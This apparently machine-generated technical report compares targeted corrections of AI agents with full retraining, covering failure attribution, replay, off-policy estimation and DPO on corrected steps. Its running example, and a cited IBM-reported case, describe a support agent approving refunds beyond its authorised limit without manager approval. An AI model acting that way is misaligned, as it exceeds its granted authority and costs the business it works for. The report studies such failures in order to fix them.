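# Correcting AI agents from logged experience: targeted fixes compared with full retraining

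## What is a targeted correction, and what counts as full retraining?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and book travel, and the software around an agent usually records every run. When a run goes wrong, the developer can use that record to make a targeted correction, which changes the agent's behaviour only in one described kind of situation, or to retrain the model with better data or rewards. Few studies compare the two directly, and the comparison is harder to interpret because researchers use "retraining" for several different things.

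Suppose an online shop's support agent may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars itself but needs a manager's approval for anything above that. A customer writes in about a broken laptop. The agent finds the order, looks at a photo of the cracked screen, and calls the refund tool for 900 dollars without asking anyone. According to the Korean trade outlet Digital Today, Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described a real case in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself.

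The record of this run is a trajectory. For each step, it holds the state (everything in the model's context at that moment, including instructions, messages and earlier tool results), the action, and the observation that came back. It also holds the final outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the outcome from the agent's final message. If an agent says it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation, the outcome is that no flight was booked. A log stores the trajectories of an agent in use, along with any user reactions or outcome checks. User reactions can be wrong about the outcome, and for the laptop refund, a five-star rating from the customer would be badly misleading.

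An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. (From here on, this report calls the shop's refund policy the "refund rule" to avoid confusion.) Suppose that just before the payment the policy gave 70% to paying at once, 20% to asking a manager, and 10% to asking the customer for more detail. That step is a decision point, since the agent could have acted otherwise. It is also a critical step, because asking the manager would have turned a failed run into a successful one. A correction has to move probability from paying to asking the manager, in this state and in others like it. The critical step is rarely this obvious in real logs, and finding it is a separate research problem.

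The policy is a property of the whole agent. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness: the prompts, tools, memory and code around it. A developer can therefore change the policy without changing the model.

### How the weights get their values

A model's weights are the billions of numbers in its matrices. Pretraining first sets these weights by having the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs the same calculation on a much smaller set of good example answers. Some developers then add a round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the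 model produces its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole training sequence for an open model with 32 billion weights, including every intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Pretraining, including two shorter stages on selected data and long documents, took about 47 days. SFT, DPO and RL together took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good learning rates. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the total cost for the cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs comes to 2.75 million dollars.

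None of these stages stores the handling of refunds in a separate place in the model. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) explains that each fact is spread across many weights and that each weight affects many facts. There is no reason to expect a habit, such as paying a polite customer promptly, to be stored more separately. Any change to the weights that removes the habit may therefore disturb something else.

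Changing all the weights is also expensive to do and to store, which is why Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed training a small addition. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and training then adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is the number of features the addition measures in the layer's input and the number of directions in which it can push the output, so $r = 4$ gives four of each. Because $r$ is small, the number of trainable values falls from $d \times k$ to $r(d + k)$. For one square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, rank 4 reduces it from about 151 million to 98,304. When Hu and colleagues applied rank 4 to two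 kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Subtracting $BA$ from the updated matrix restores the original.

A small adapter can still harm performance on many inputs, because it acts on every input that passes through the layer it is added to. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter for each mistake and found that their agent performed worse with the wrong adapter loaded than with none.

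### Where a correction can go

Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, identifies three places where an agent can learn: the model, the harness, and the context outside both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a more formal version, in which experience updates the model's parameters, a persistent state outside them, or both. A slightly finer division is more useful to someone who has to fix the refund agent.

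| Place | What the refund fix looks like | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A stored note that refunds above 500 dollars need a manager's approval before payment, for the agent to retrieve in later refund cases | Delete the note |
| Prompt or tool code | A sentence in the standing instructions, or a check in the refund tool that rejects amounts above 500 dollars without an approval number | Revert the edit |
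| Adapter | A low-rank addition trained on example conversations in which the agent asks the manager first | Unload the adapter |
| Selected weights | A computed change to a few matrices (model editing) that ties large refunds to asking for approval | Subtract the change, if someone kept it |
| All weights | Further training of the whole model on corrected refund conversations | Go back to the earlier checkpoint and lose whatever training came after it |

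For a rule this clear, few corrections work better than the check in the refund tool. The model may still try to pay at once, but the tool will block the payment. *Continual Learning for AI Agents* (Feizi, 2026), a talk by the founder of RELAI, which sells a system for improving agents from their failures, also lists an approval gate in the workflow as a possible repair for a skipped escalation. Many failures can't be fixed with such a check, though. Code can't determine whether the photo of the cracked screen is convincing, so the correction has to change the model's judgement through text or weights.

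A note in memory works only if the agent looks for it, finds it and follows it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights. Their system prompt includes an instruction to search past lessons before completing a task, and the written rules take precedence over those lessons. An agent can also be given a note that is irrelevant to its task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent whose shared memory adds a repair rule for boundary conditions to its prompts for sorting tasks.

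One remedy is to store each lesson with the conditions for using it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) does this for database queries. For example, a query meant to find people aged at least 18 wrongly searches for ages above 18. The system tests the corrected comparison and saves it with the requirement that the boundary value counts. A later request for people strictly above 18 should then keep the strict comparison. The boundary also matters in the refund rule. A refund of exactly 500 dollars needs no approval, so a note to "check with a manager from 500 dollars" would fix the old error but introduce a new one.

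### Three meanings of full retraining

The most drastic form of full retraining is pretraining the model again on changed data. Zhu and colleagues considered this for outdated facts and dismissed it as impractical, since someone would have to find and rewrite every passage that supports the old fact and then pay for the training. They also argued that a retrained model should be about as accurate on the new facts as on any others, so if its general accuracy is mediocre, its accuracy on the corrected facts will be too. New pretraining would not help the refund agent, because the shop's 500-dollar threshold was presumably never in the pretraining text and there is no passage to rewrite.

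Repeating post-training from an earlier checkpoint is more plausible. The developer returns to the model from before SFT or RL, changes the examples or the reward (say, by adding a penalty for every unapproved refund above 500 dollars), and reruns that stage and all later ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows what this involves, although its subject is what a model reveals about its training data. The experiment starts from a checkpoint of OLMo 2, a model with one billion weights, saved at training step 1,907,359 with the internal state of the training algorithm. It then runs midtraining, SFT, DPO and two RL stages, each continuing from the last, with the same post-training settings for the altered model and a control. A fair comparison of retraining with a targeted fix would need similar controls. It would also need the checkpoint and the training data, which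 a shop that rents a closed model doesn't have.

In its loosest sense, full retraining means fine-tuning all of the finished model's weights on a mixture of old and new data, such as earlier training material and corrected refund cases. This doesn't repeat any stage of training, and is called full retraining only because it updates every weight and reuses old data. Including old data may not prevent forgetting. In preliminary experiments, Zhu and colleagues mixed changed and unchanged facts in each batch, but the model still forgot because the mixture biased training towards the changed facts.

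Many papers compare against fine-tuning all weights on the new data alone, rather than against any of these. The difference is easy to miss because full fine-tuning can also be described as retraining. The abstract of *LoRA*, for example, says that full fine-tuning "retrains all model parameters". On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the LoRA version of the model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 against 86.4 for full fine-tuning, with 0.3 million trainable weights against 125 million. This is good evidence that a small adapter can learn a new task as well as an update to every weight can, but it doesn't show how either would compare with repeating a training stage. Zhu and colleagues ruled out retraining because of its cost, and likewise compared forms of fine-tuning with one another. The main comparisons in Kansal and colleagues are with retries, written lessons and a single shared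 adapter.

Fine-tuning on the new data alone can also be a weak baseline, so a method can beat it by a wide margin and still be worse than retraining. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model only on the changed facts, without constraints, its accuracy was high on those facts but fell to almost zero on the others.

### What a good correction has to achieve

Let $F$ be the class of cases the agent gets wrong (refunds above 500 dollars), let $C_1, \dots, C_K$ be the classes it already handles, and let $J(\pi; C)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on class $C$. A good correction produces a new policy $\pi'$ that solves

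$$\max_{\pi'} \; J(\pi'; F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi'; C_i) \ge J(\pi; C_i), \quad i = 1, \dots, K$$

Feizi gives almost exactly this objective for agents, but the idea is older. Zhu and colleagues minimised the loss on changed facts while limiting the rise in average loss on unchanged facts to a small amount $\delta$. An average protects less than a separate condition for each class, because an agent can satisfy it while getting slightly better at address changes and much worse at cancellations. Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, sets a separate condition for each earlier task. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) explains that the method stores some examples from every earlier task and looks for an update that lowers the loss on the new task without raising the loss on any of the stored sets.

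Even the averaged condition took a lot of computation to enforce, so Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a limit on how far the weights may move. The model fails to learn the new facts if the limit is very tight and forgets the old ones if it is very loose. Distance between weights only approximates difference in behaviour, and it cannot measure the effect of a correction in memory or tool code, which leaves the weights unchanged.

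Developers therefore have to run the corrected agent to test it. The log alone is not enough, because it records what the old policy did, and the new policy will take actions whose results were never recorded. Feizi argues that the developer must turn the logged failure into a replayable test, with working or simulated tools, a simulated customer and a grading rule. Each of these can differ from real conditions.

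An agent's results also vary by chance from run to run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so one successful rerun of the laptop case proves little. This variation also makes the constraint too strict as written, because an unchanged agent measured twice would appear to get worse on nearly half the classes. Any test therefore needs a tolerance and many runs.

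Six yardsticks follow from the objective and from these difficulties.

- Success on the failed case: the agent meets the same customer and the same laptop again, and asks the manager.
- Generality: it also asks about a 650-dollar coat, or when the customer writes in French and calls the refund "compensation". Zhu and colleagues checked for this by wording the test questions differently from the training ones.
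- Locality: a 450-dollar refund still goes straight through, and password resets work as before. An agent that asks the manager about everything would do perfectly on success and generality, so Anthropic's advice to test cases where a behaviour should not occur matters as much as testing the ones where it should.
- Retention: once the developer has fixed the refund class, it joins the cases already handled, and the next correction must not break it. Forgetting is the failure on this count.
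- Cost: this includes human time and testing as well as computing. Kansal and colleagues train one adapter in about a minute and a half on a single GPU, not counting the time to write its examples. The regression tests (checks that old behaviour is still right) multiply as corrections accumulate, and Feizi asks for a method whose cost grows more slowly than the number of past cases without supplying one.
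- Ease of inspection and reversal: tests only sample the agent's behaviour, so some bad corrections will get through, and the developer then has to find and remove them. Anyone can read a note in memory. An adapter is easy to unload, but reading its matrices will not tell the shop where it set the threshold.

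## Can a log show which decision caused the failure?

The faulty decision can be much harder to identify when an earlier mistake led to it. In the laptop case, the agent paid 900 dollars when it should have asked a manager. Suppose that before paying, it had looked up the refund rule and wrongly noted that it could pay up to 1,000 dollars by itself. Given that note, paying would have been sensible. A developer who trained the agent to hesitate before payments would correct only a consequence of the mistake, and the agent would go on misreading rules.

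Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a failure. It is difficult largely because an early error changes every later state. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of coding, terminal and bioinformatics agents. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, though some of that ratio may reflect hard tasks. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this effect downstream contamination. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page, and those steps look worse than the click itself.

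There may also be no single cause. If the refund tool had warned that 900 dollars was over the limit and the agent had confirmed anyway, either a correct summary or heeding the warning would have prevented the payment. Sometimes the task or its test is broken, and the agent isn't at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that separates these defects from agent failures, but the system's weaker judge models classified failures as task defects too often.

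The most basic problem is that the log records only the action the agent took. It doesn't record what the manager would have answered if the agent had acted differently, so someone has to guess or run the agent again.

### How well do models find the faulty step?

Who&When (2025) was the early benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 126 from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from hand-built teams. Given the log, a method must name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition. Everything before step $t$ stays fixed, a feasible better action replaces the one at $t$, and the run continues from there. The root cause is the earliest $t$ at which this produces success. Taken literally, this definition can put the blame too early. The refund agent could have asked the manager as its first action,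 before it found the order, so annotators need some common sense to decide which actions were mistakes.

Early results were poor. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best exact-step accuracy on Who&When at about 14%. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by searching the log in stages. It first works out how the task should go without looking at the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistaken reasoning doesn't mislead it. It then marks steps that deviate from this expectation and labels how they depend on one another, so it can drop those that only carry an earlier error forward. Finally, it considers whether fixing each of the three best candidates would have produced the right answer. FALAT's best configurations identified the exact step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs but only 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones, compared with 37.3% and 17.0%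 for CHIEF, an earlier system, with the same underlying models.

Newer and larger judges also usually miss the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in runs of up to 200 steps, and the best of six frontier models found it in 26.8% of coding runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. A guess close to the right step can still help a developer who will read the surrounding steps, but it is less useful to an automatic training procedure, which would attach the correction to the wrong state.

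Human labels are expensive and debatable, so *Who&When Pro* generates failures whose faulty step is already known. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there, and lets the run fail. This gives 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution on the single-agent runs is already "nearly saturated", so that paper excludes them from its own tests.

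Some of this success may have little to do with diagnosis. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that in the benchmark's runs from ALFAgent, a text-game agent, injecting an error leaves no reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but lost up to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary task-related reasoning after the error, because they had learned to find where the text stops. No customer-service log will contain this cue, so such a judge could do very well in testing and still be useless to the shop.

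Methods can still use shortcuts to predict labels produced by replay. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) derives labels for τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by deterministic replay, and these labels depend so heavily on a step's position that a method can score well using position alone. Some of the failures are also omissions, where the agent made no wrong change to the database, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up.

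### Rerunning the agent from a suspect step

Shah's Causal Agent Replay tests a suspect step by running it again. For step $k$ of a failed run, the procedure is:

1. Restore the exact state before the step.
2. Let the same policy choose again, with no hint that anything went wrong.
3. Let the agent continue to the end with simulated tools, and score the outcome.
4. Repeat this many times and measure how far the failure rate has moved from the observed run, with a confidence interval.

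In the original laptop run, without the mistaken summary, the policy had a 20% chance of asking the manager. Out of 100 reruns from the payment step, about 20 go straight to the manager, and a few others may do so after first questioning the customer. Rerunning from the closing message to the customer doesn't prevent the failure, because the money has already gone.

Rerunning from the order lookup, a harmless step before the payment, also rescues at least 20 of 100 runs, because the agent then makes the payment decision again. Every early step therefore seems to have caused the failure. To correct for this, Shah picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, which is the last point at which deciding again could save the run. Here that step is the payment. In the version with the mistaken note, the agent would pay almost every time once it had written the note, so the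 rule would correctly pick the summary instead.

Testing steps one at a time still overcounts blame when a failure requires two errors together. Correcting either error saves the run even if the other remains, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to about double. Shah therefore also computes Shapley values, a game theory method that averages a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that could be held fixed or redrawn. In a constructed example where two steps had to go wrong together, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step received about zero. The sum, 0.909, nearly matches the true total of 0.91. Shah validated both estimators only on small synthetic models with planted causes, so the results show that the arithmetic works but provide little evidence about real agents.

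Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did try it on real agents. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its own failed runs and estimated the prefix value $V(h_t)$, the probability that it would still succeed given the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. The loss at a step is

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

and over a failed run these losses add up to the agent's normal success rate on the task. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. Measuring this for 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, or 331 per run.

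Four OpenAI models then read the same runs and supplied 162 labels for the first mistake. Only 7 marked the decisive drop, while 67 came before it and 88 after it, including 43 at points where the run was already lost. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 107 of the labelled steps. A human annotator did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that the researchers tested. Restarting the agent at the measured restart point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, whereas restarting at a model's label slightly lowered it.

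The judges weren't necessarily wrong all 155 times. The location of the drop is uncertain, since only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 continuations at both ends of it. More importantly, $V$ measures loss relative to what this agent usually does. Suppose the refund agent pays without asking in 98% of large refunds. Its chance of success just before the payment is then about 2%, and paying lowers it by only those 2 points. A judge that marks the payment as a mistake is right, even though the curve hardly moves.

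Habitual errors are the ones a developer most wants to remove, but redrawing the agent's own choice can't reveal a better action that it almost never chooses. Shen and colleagues drew their failed runs from 21 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. The agent failed all eight attempts on another 28 of the 150 tasks, and on those the method has no decision to locate. The developer has to think of a different action, force the agent to take it, and see whether the run succeeds, which Shah's system also allows. Methods that train on corrected decisions, such as Critical Step Optimization, depend on correctly identifying the decision that caused the failure.

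Labels made by reading logs can still help in choosing between whole runs, where errors matter less than in identifying the step to change. Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier, Scout, on their human labels and used it to pick the best of several candidate runs, which raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%.

### Does attribution need an executed counterfactual?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They say that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the state mid-run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They also accept an estimator that has been checked against such interventions. For the refund agent, this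 would mean replacing the mistaken note with a correct one and counting how often the agent still pays.

The intervention has to leave the agent in a situation that could occur. Deleting the payment from the agent's context does not restore the 900 dollars to the account, so the test would put the agent in a situation it would never face, with a history that omits the payment and a bank balance that still reflects it.

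Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to measure whether a restored state behaves like the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they diverged from the live run in 9 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 cases at a 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it as well removed every divergence. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed this fault.

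The experiment used a fixed policy with no language model, and the final grade never differed. How much differences between a rerun and the original matter depends on the question. A developer who only wants success rates doesn't need each rerun to match the original exactly, as long as good and bad luck are as common in the reruns as in the originals. Replay can also fail more visibly. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs exactly, and dropped the rest.

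The argument seems right about causal claims, but a developer may not need to make one. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accepts a diagnosis if the proposed fix works on replay, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. An approval check at the payment step would pass this test even if the error began with the summary. The check would protect the shop from that particular loss, but the misreading would recur elsewhere.

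### Working without step labels or reruns

Many deployed agents can't be rerun because nobody has built simulated versions of their tools. They still leave plenty of failed runs, with no faulty step marked. SOAP, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses these runs to give each step an error score. It passes each run through an open-weight model and takes the model's internal representation of every step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the representations show what ordinary steps look like, and a step that fits these patterns poorly gets a high score. SOAP then adds some of a suspicious step's score to the earlier steps it drew on heavily, as judged by the model's attention weights.

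With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of its Who&When test runs from algorithm-generated systems and 34.5% of those from hand-crafted ones. The second figure is 10 runs out of 29, so it could easily change by several points. The method also used some labels, since the researchers chose its settings on a separate labelled fifth of the data.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use two checkpoints of a model, one from after reinforcement learning and a reference from before it. They score an action by

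$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant from training. If training made the action more likely, it presumably helped to earn reward, so a low score suggests a bad step. They prove that the score equals the action's advantage over the policy's average behaviour, provided that the trained policy is optimal for its training objective. Real policies aren't, and the objective may be wrong too. If the rewards favoured quick refunds, an unapproved payment would score well. The method also needs both sets of weights, which rules out most closed models.

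### Estimating a correction from the log alone

A developer can skip the question of blame and ask how a proposed correction would have performed on past cases. Off-policy estimation answers this using runs that a different policy produced. The standard tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would produce more often. For $n$ runs with outcomes $Y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), old policy $\pi$ and new policy $\pi'$, the estimated success rate is

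$$\hat{J}(\pi') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi'(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of steps in run $i$. The probabilities of customer and tool responses cancel in the weight because they are the same under both policies, given the same state and action. Where possible, outcomes should come from a real check rather than from user reactions, since mistakes in reading those reactions become errors in the estimate.

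Take a more stubborn refund agent than the one above, which escalates to a manager in only 2% of large refunds. The correction raises this to 90% and changes nothing else. Every other step then contributes a ratio of 1, and only the refund decision counts:

$$w_{\text{escalate}} = \frac{0.9}{0.02} = 45, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx 0.10$$

A log of 1,000 such cases holds about 20 escalations. If 18 of them ended well and every other run failed, the estimated success rate is $18 \times 45 / 1000 = 0.81$. The developer gets this estimate without running the correction, but it depends heavily on a few runs, since each successful escalation adds 4.5 percentage points. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, the 1,000 weighted runs are about as informative as 25 runs of the new policy.

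If the developer retrains the model and the new policy differs at 20 steps of each run, even a modest ratio of 1.5 at each step gives a weight of $1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$. Weights average 1 under the old policy, so at most about one run in 3,300 can be this heavy, and a log of 1,000 runs probably contains none. The estimate then depends on whichever moderately heavy runs the log contains. If the log does include a run with a weight near 3,300, that run dominates the estimate.

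This is an advantage of targeted corrections only if they leave the rest of the agent's behavior unchanged. An adapter slightly changes the probability of every token the agent writes, and a new-to-old probability ratio of 1.01 per token multiplies to about 7 over 200 tokens. The developer also needs the old policy's probabilities. If the log doesn't include them, the developer can roughly estimate them by sampling the old model repeatedly from the same state, as long as that version is still available.

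This reweighting fails if the old agent never escalated. The ratio for an escalated run would then require division by zero, but no error appears because the log contains no such runs. It contains only 1,000 unapproved payments, each with a weight of 0.1. The average weight is therefore 0.1 when it should be close to 1, which shows that 90% of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the log. A common variant of the formula hides this problem by dividing by the total weight to make the estimate more stable. The result is then just the average outcome of the unapproved payments.

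Neither more logs from the same agent nor a better judge of those logs can supply the missing action, so the developer has to get it elsewhere, perhaps from cases that human staff handled or from a replay that forces an escalation to a simulated manager. The live agent could also escalate a small random share of large refunds. This carries little risk because an unnecessary question to a manager takes only a few minutes, but it would be a much worse idea if the untested action were the payment.

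## How does training on corrected decisions work, and does it beat training on whole runs?

After finding a faulty step and a better action for it, a developer can use them as training data. The state at that step comes from the log, and the better action comes from a person, a stronger model or a new attempt by the agent. Fine-tuning then makes the better action more likely in that state. In the few direct comparisons, this has worked better than training on whole successful and failed runs, though much of the gain depended on running the better action to check that it led to success.

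### Why use states the agent reaches itself?

Training the agent to copy runs from skilled staff is simpler, but it doesn't teach the agent to recover from its own mistakes. The agent sometimes misreads the refund rule, writes a mistaken note, and then has to decide about a payment with that note on the screen. Skilled staff don't misread the rule, so their runs contain no examples of how to recover from such a note.

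Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

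$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake may lead to unfamiliar states where it does badly for up to $T$ more steps. For a 20-step run and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 4, equal to four completely wasted steps. Some problems really do show this quadratic growth.

The result is better if the learner has error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

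$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of $u = 2$, the bound for the same 20-step run falls from 4 to 0.4. If mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The agent can repair a mistaken note by rereading the rule, but it has no reliable way to recover the 900 dollars.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, trains a learner to do well in the states its own actions lead to. The learner first trains on expert runs. It then acts on its own, and the expert says what to do in each state it visited. The learner trains again on the earlier data plus these answers. A log of an agent's failures already contains the visited states, so the developer needs only the expert's answers.

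DAgger trains each new policy on all the data so far, including the original demonstrations, so its guarantee doesn't cover updates on the latest corrections alone. Most of the methods below make such updates, so the guarantee can't be used to justify these quick fixes. DAgger is closer to the loosest form of full retraining, which uses a mixture of old and new data.

The case against plain imitation is also weaker than it looked in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied imitation with the log loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same model at every step, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with run length, and DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. The proof assumes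 that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can still grow quadratically.

Foster and colleagues still expect expert answers in the learner's own states to help in practice, for reasons the standard assumptions are too coarse to capture. For a developer with a log, the most obvious reason is that corrections are more efficient. Most steps in a staff member's run show the agent something it already does correctly, whereas each correction from a failed run addresses an error the agent has made.

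### What does DPO do with one pair?

DPO is the most common way to train on these corrections. Each training example has a state $s$, a chosen action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$. At the payment step, the chosen action is to ask the manager and the rejected action is to pay at once.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences. The policy should earn a high reward $r(s,a)$ without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best policy for this goal is

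$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

$Z(s)$ is very hard to compute, but a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, a judge prefers $a^+$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both actions belong to the same state, so $Z(s)$ cancels. The loss for one pair is then

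$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho^+ - \rho^-)\big), \qquad \rho^{\pm} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\pm} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{\pm} \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Each $\rho$ is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the action more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

With $\beta = 0.5$, both log-ratios are 0 before training and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training moves the chosen action's log-ratio to $+1$ and the rejected action's to $-2$, the margin is $0.5 \times (1 + 2) = 1.5$ and the loss falls to about 0.20. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-4$ give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen action has become less likely. For the agent that started with a 20% chance of asking the manager, that chance rises to about 54% in the first case and falls to about 7% in the second.

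| | Before training | Log-ratios +1 and −2 | Log-ratios −1 and −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager (chosen) | 20% | 54% | 7% |
| Pay at once (rejected) | 70% | 9% | 1% |
| Ask the customer for more detail | 10% | 36% | 91% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last column, the agent has stopped making unapproved payments, but it now questions nearly every customer and rarely reaches the manager. A developer who watched only the loss would think the training had gone equally well in both cases.

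This happens because both actions depend on the same weights, so making one less likely can also make a similar one less likely. If the model kept a separate score for each action, an update on one pair would always make the chosen action more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with single pairs of one-word answers. When they trained the one-billion-weight model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". The update cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining difference can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

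When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, this effect lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss, a common remedy.

Pairs from a single step may be especially prone to this, because "request approval for a 900-dollar refund" and "issue a 900-dollar refund" share most of their words. Removing similar pairs makes less sense when the developer has only a few corrections for the mistake. At the least, the developer should track both the loss and the probability of the chosen action during training.

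### Pairs from whole runs and from single steps

Pairs of whole runs are the easiest to collect, because nobody has to find the faulty step. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). ETO first fine-tunes the agent on expert runs, then has it attempt each training task. It pairs the agent's failures with the expert's successes on the same tasks and applies DPO to the pairs. With a Llama model of 7 billion weights, ETO raised the average score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 63.1 to 67.4. On variations of science experiments that the agent hadn't seen in training, the score rose from 53.0 to 65.0.

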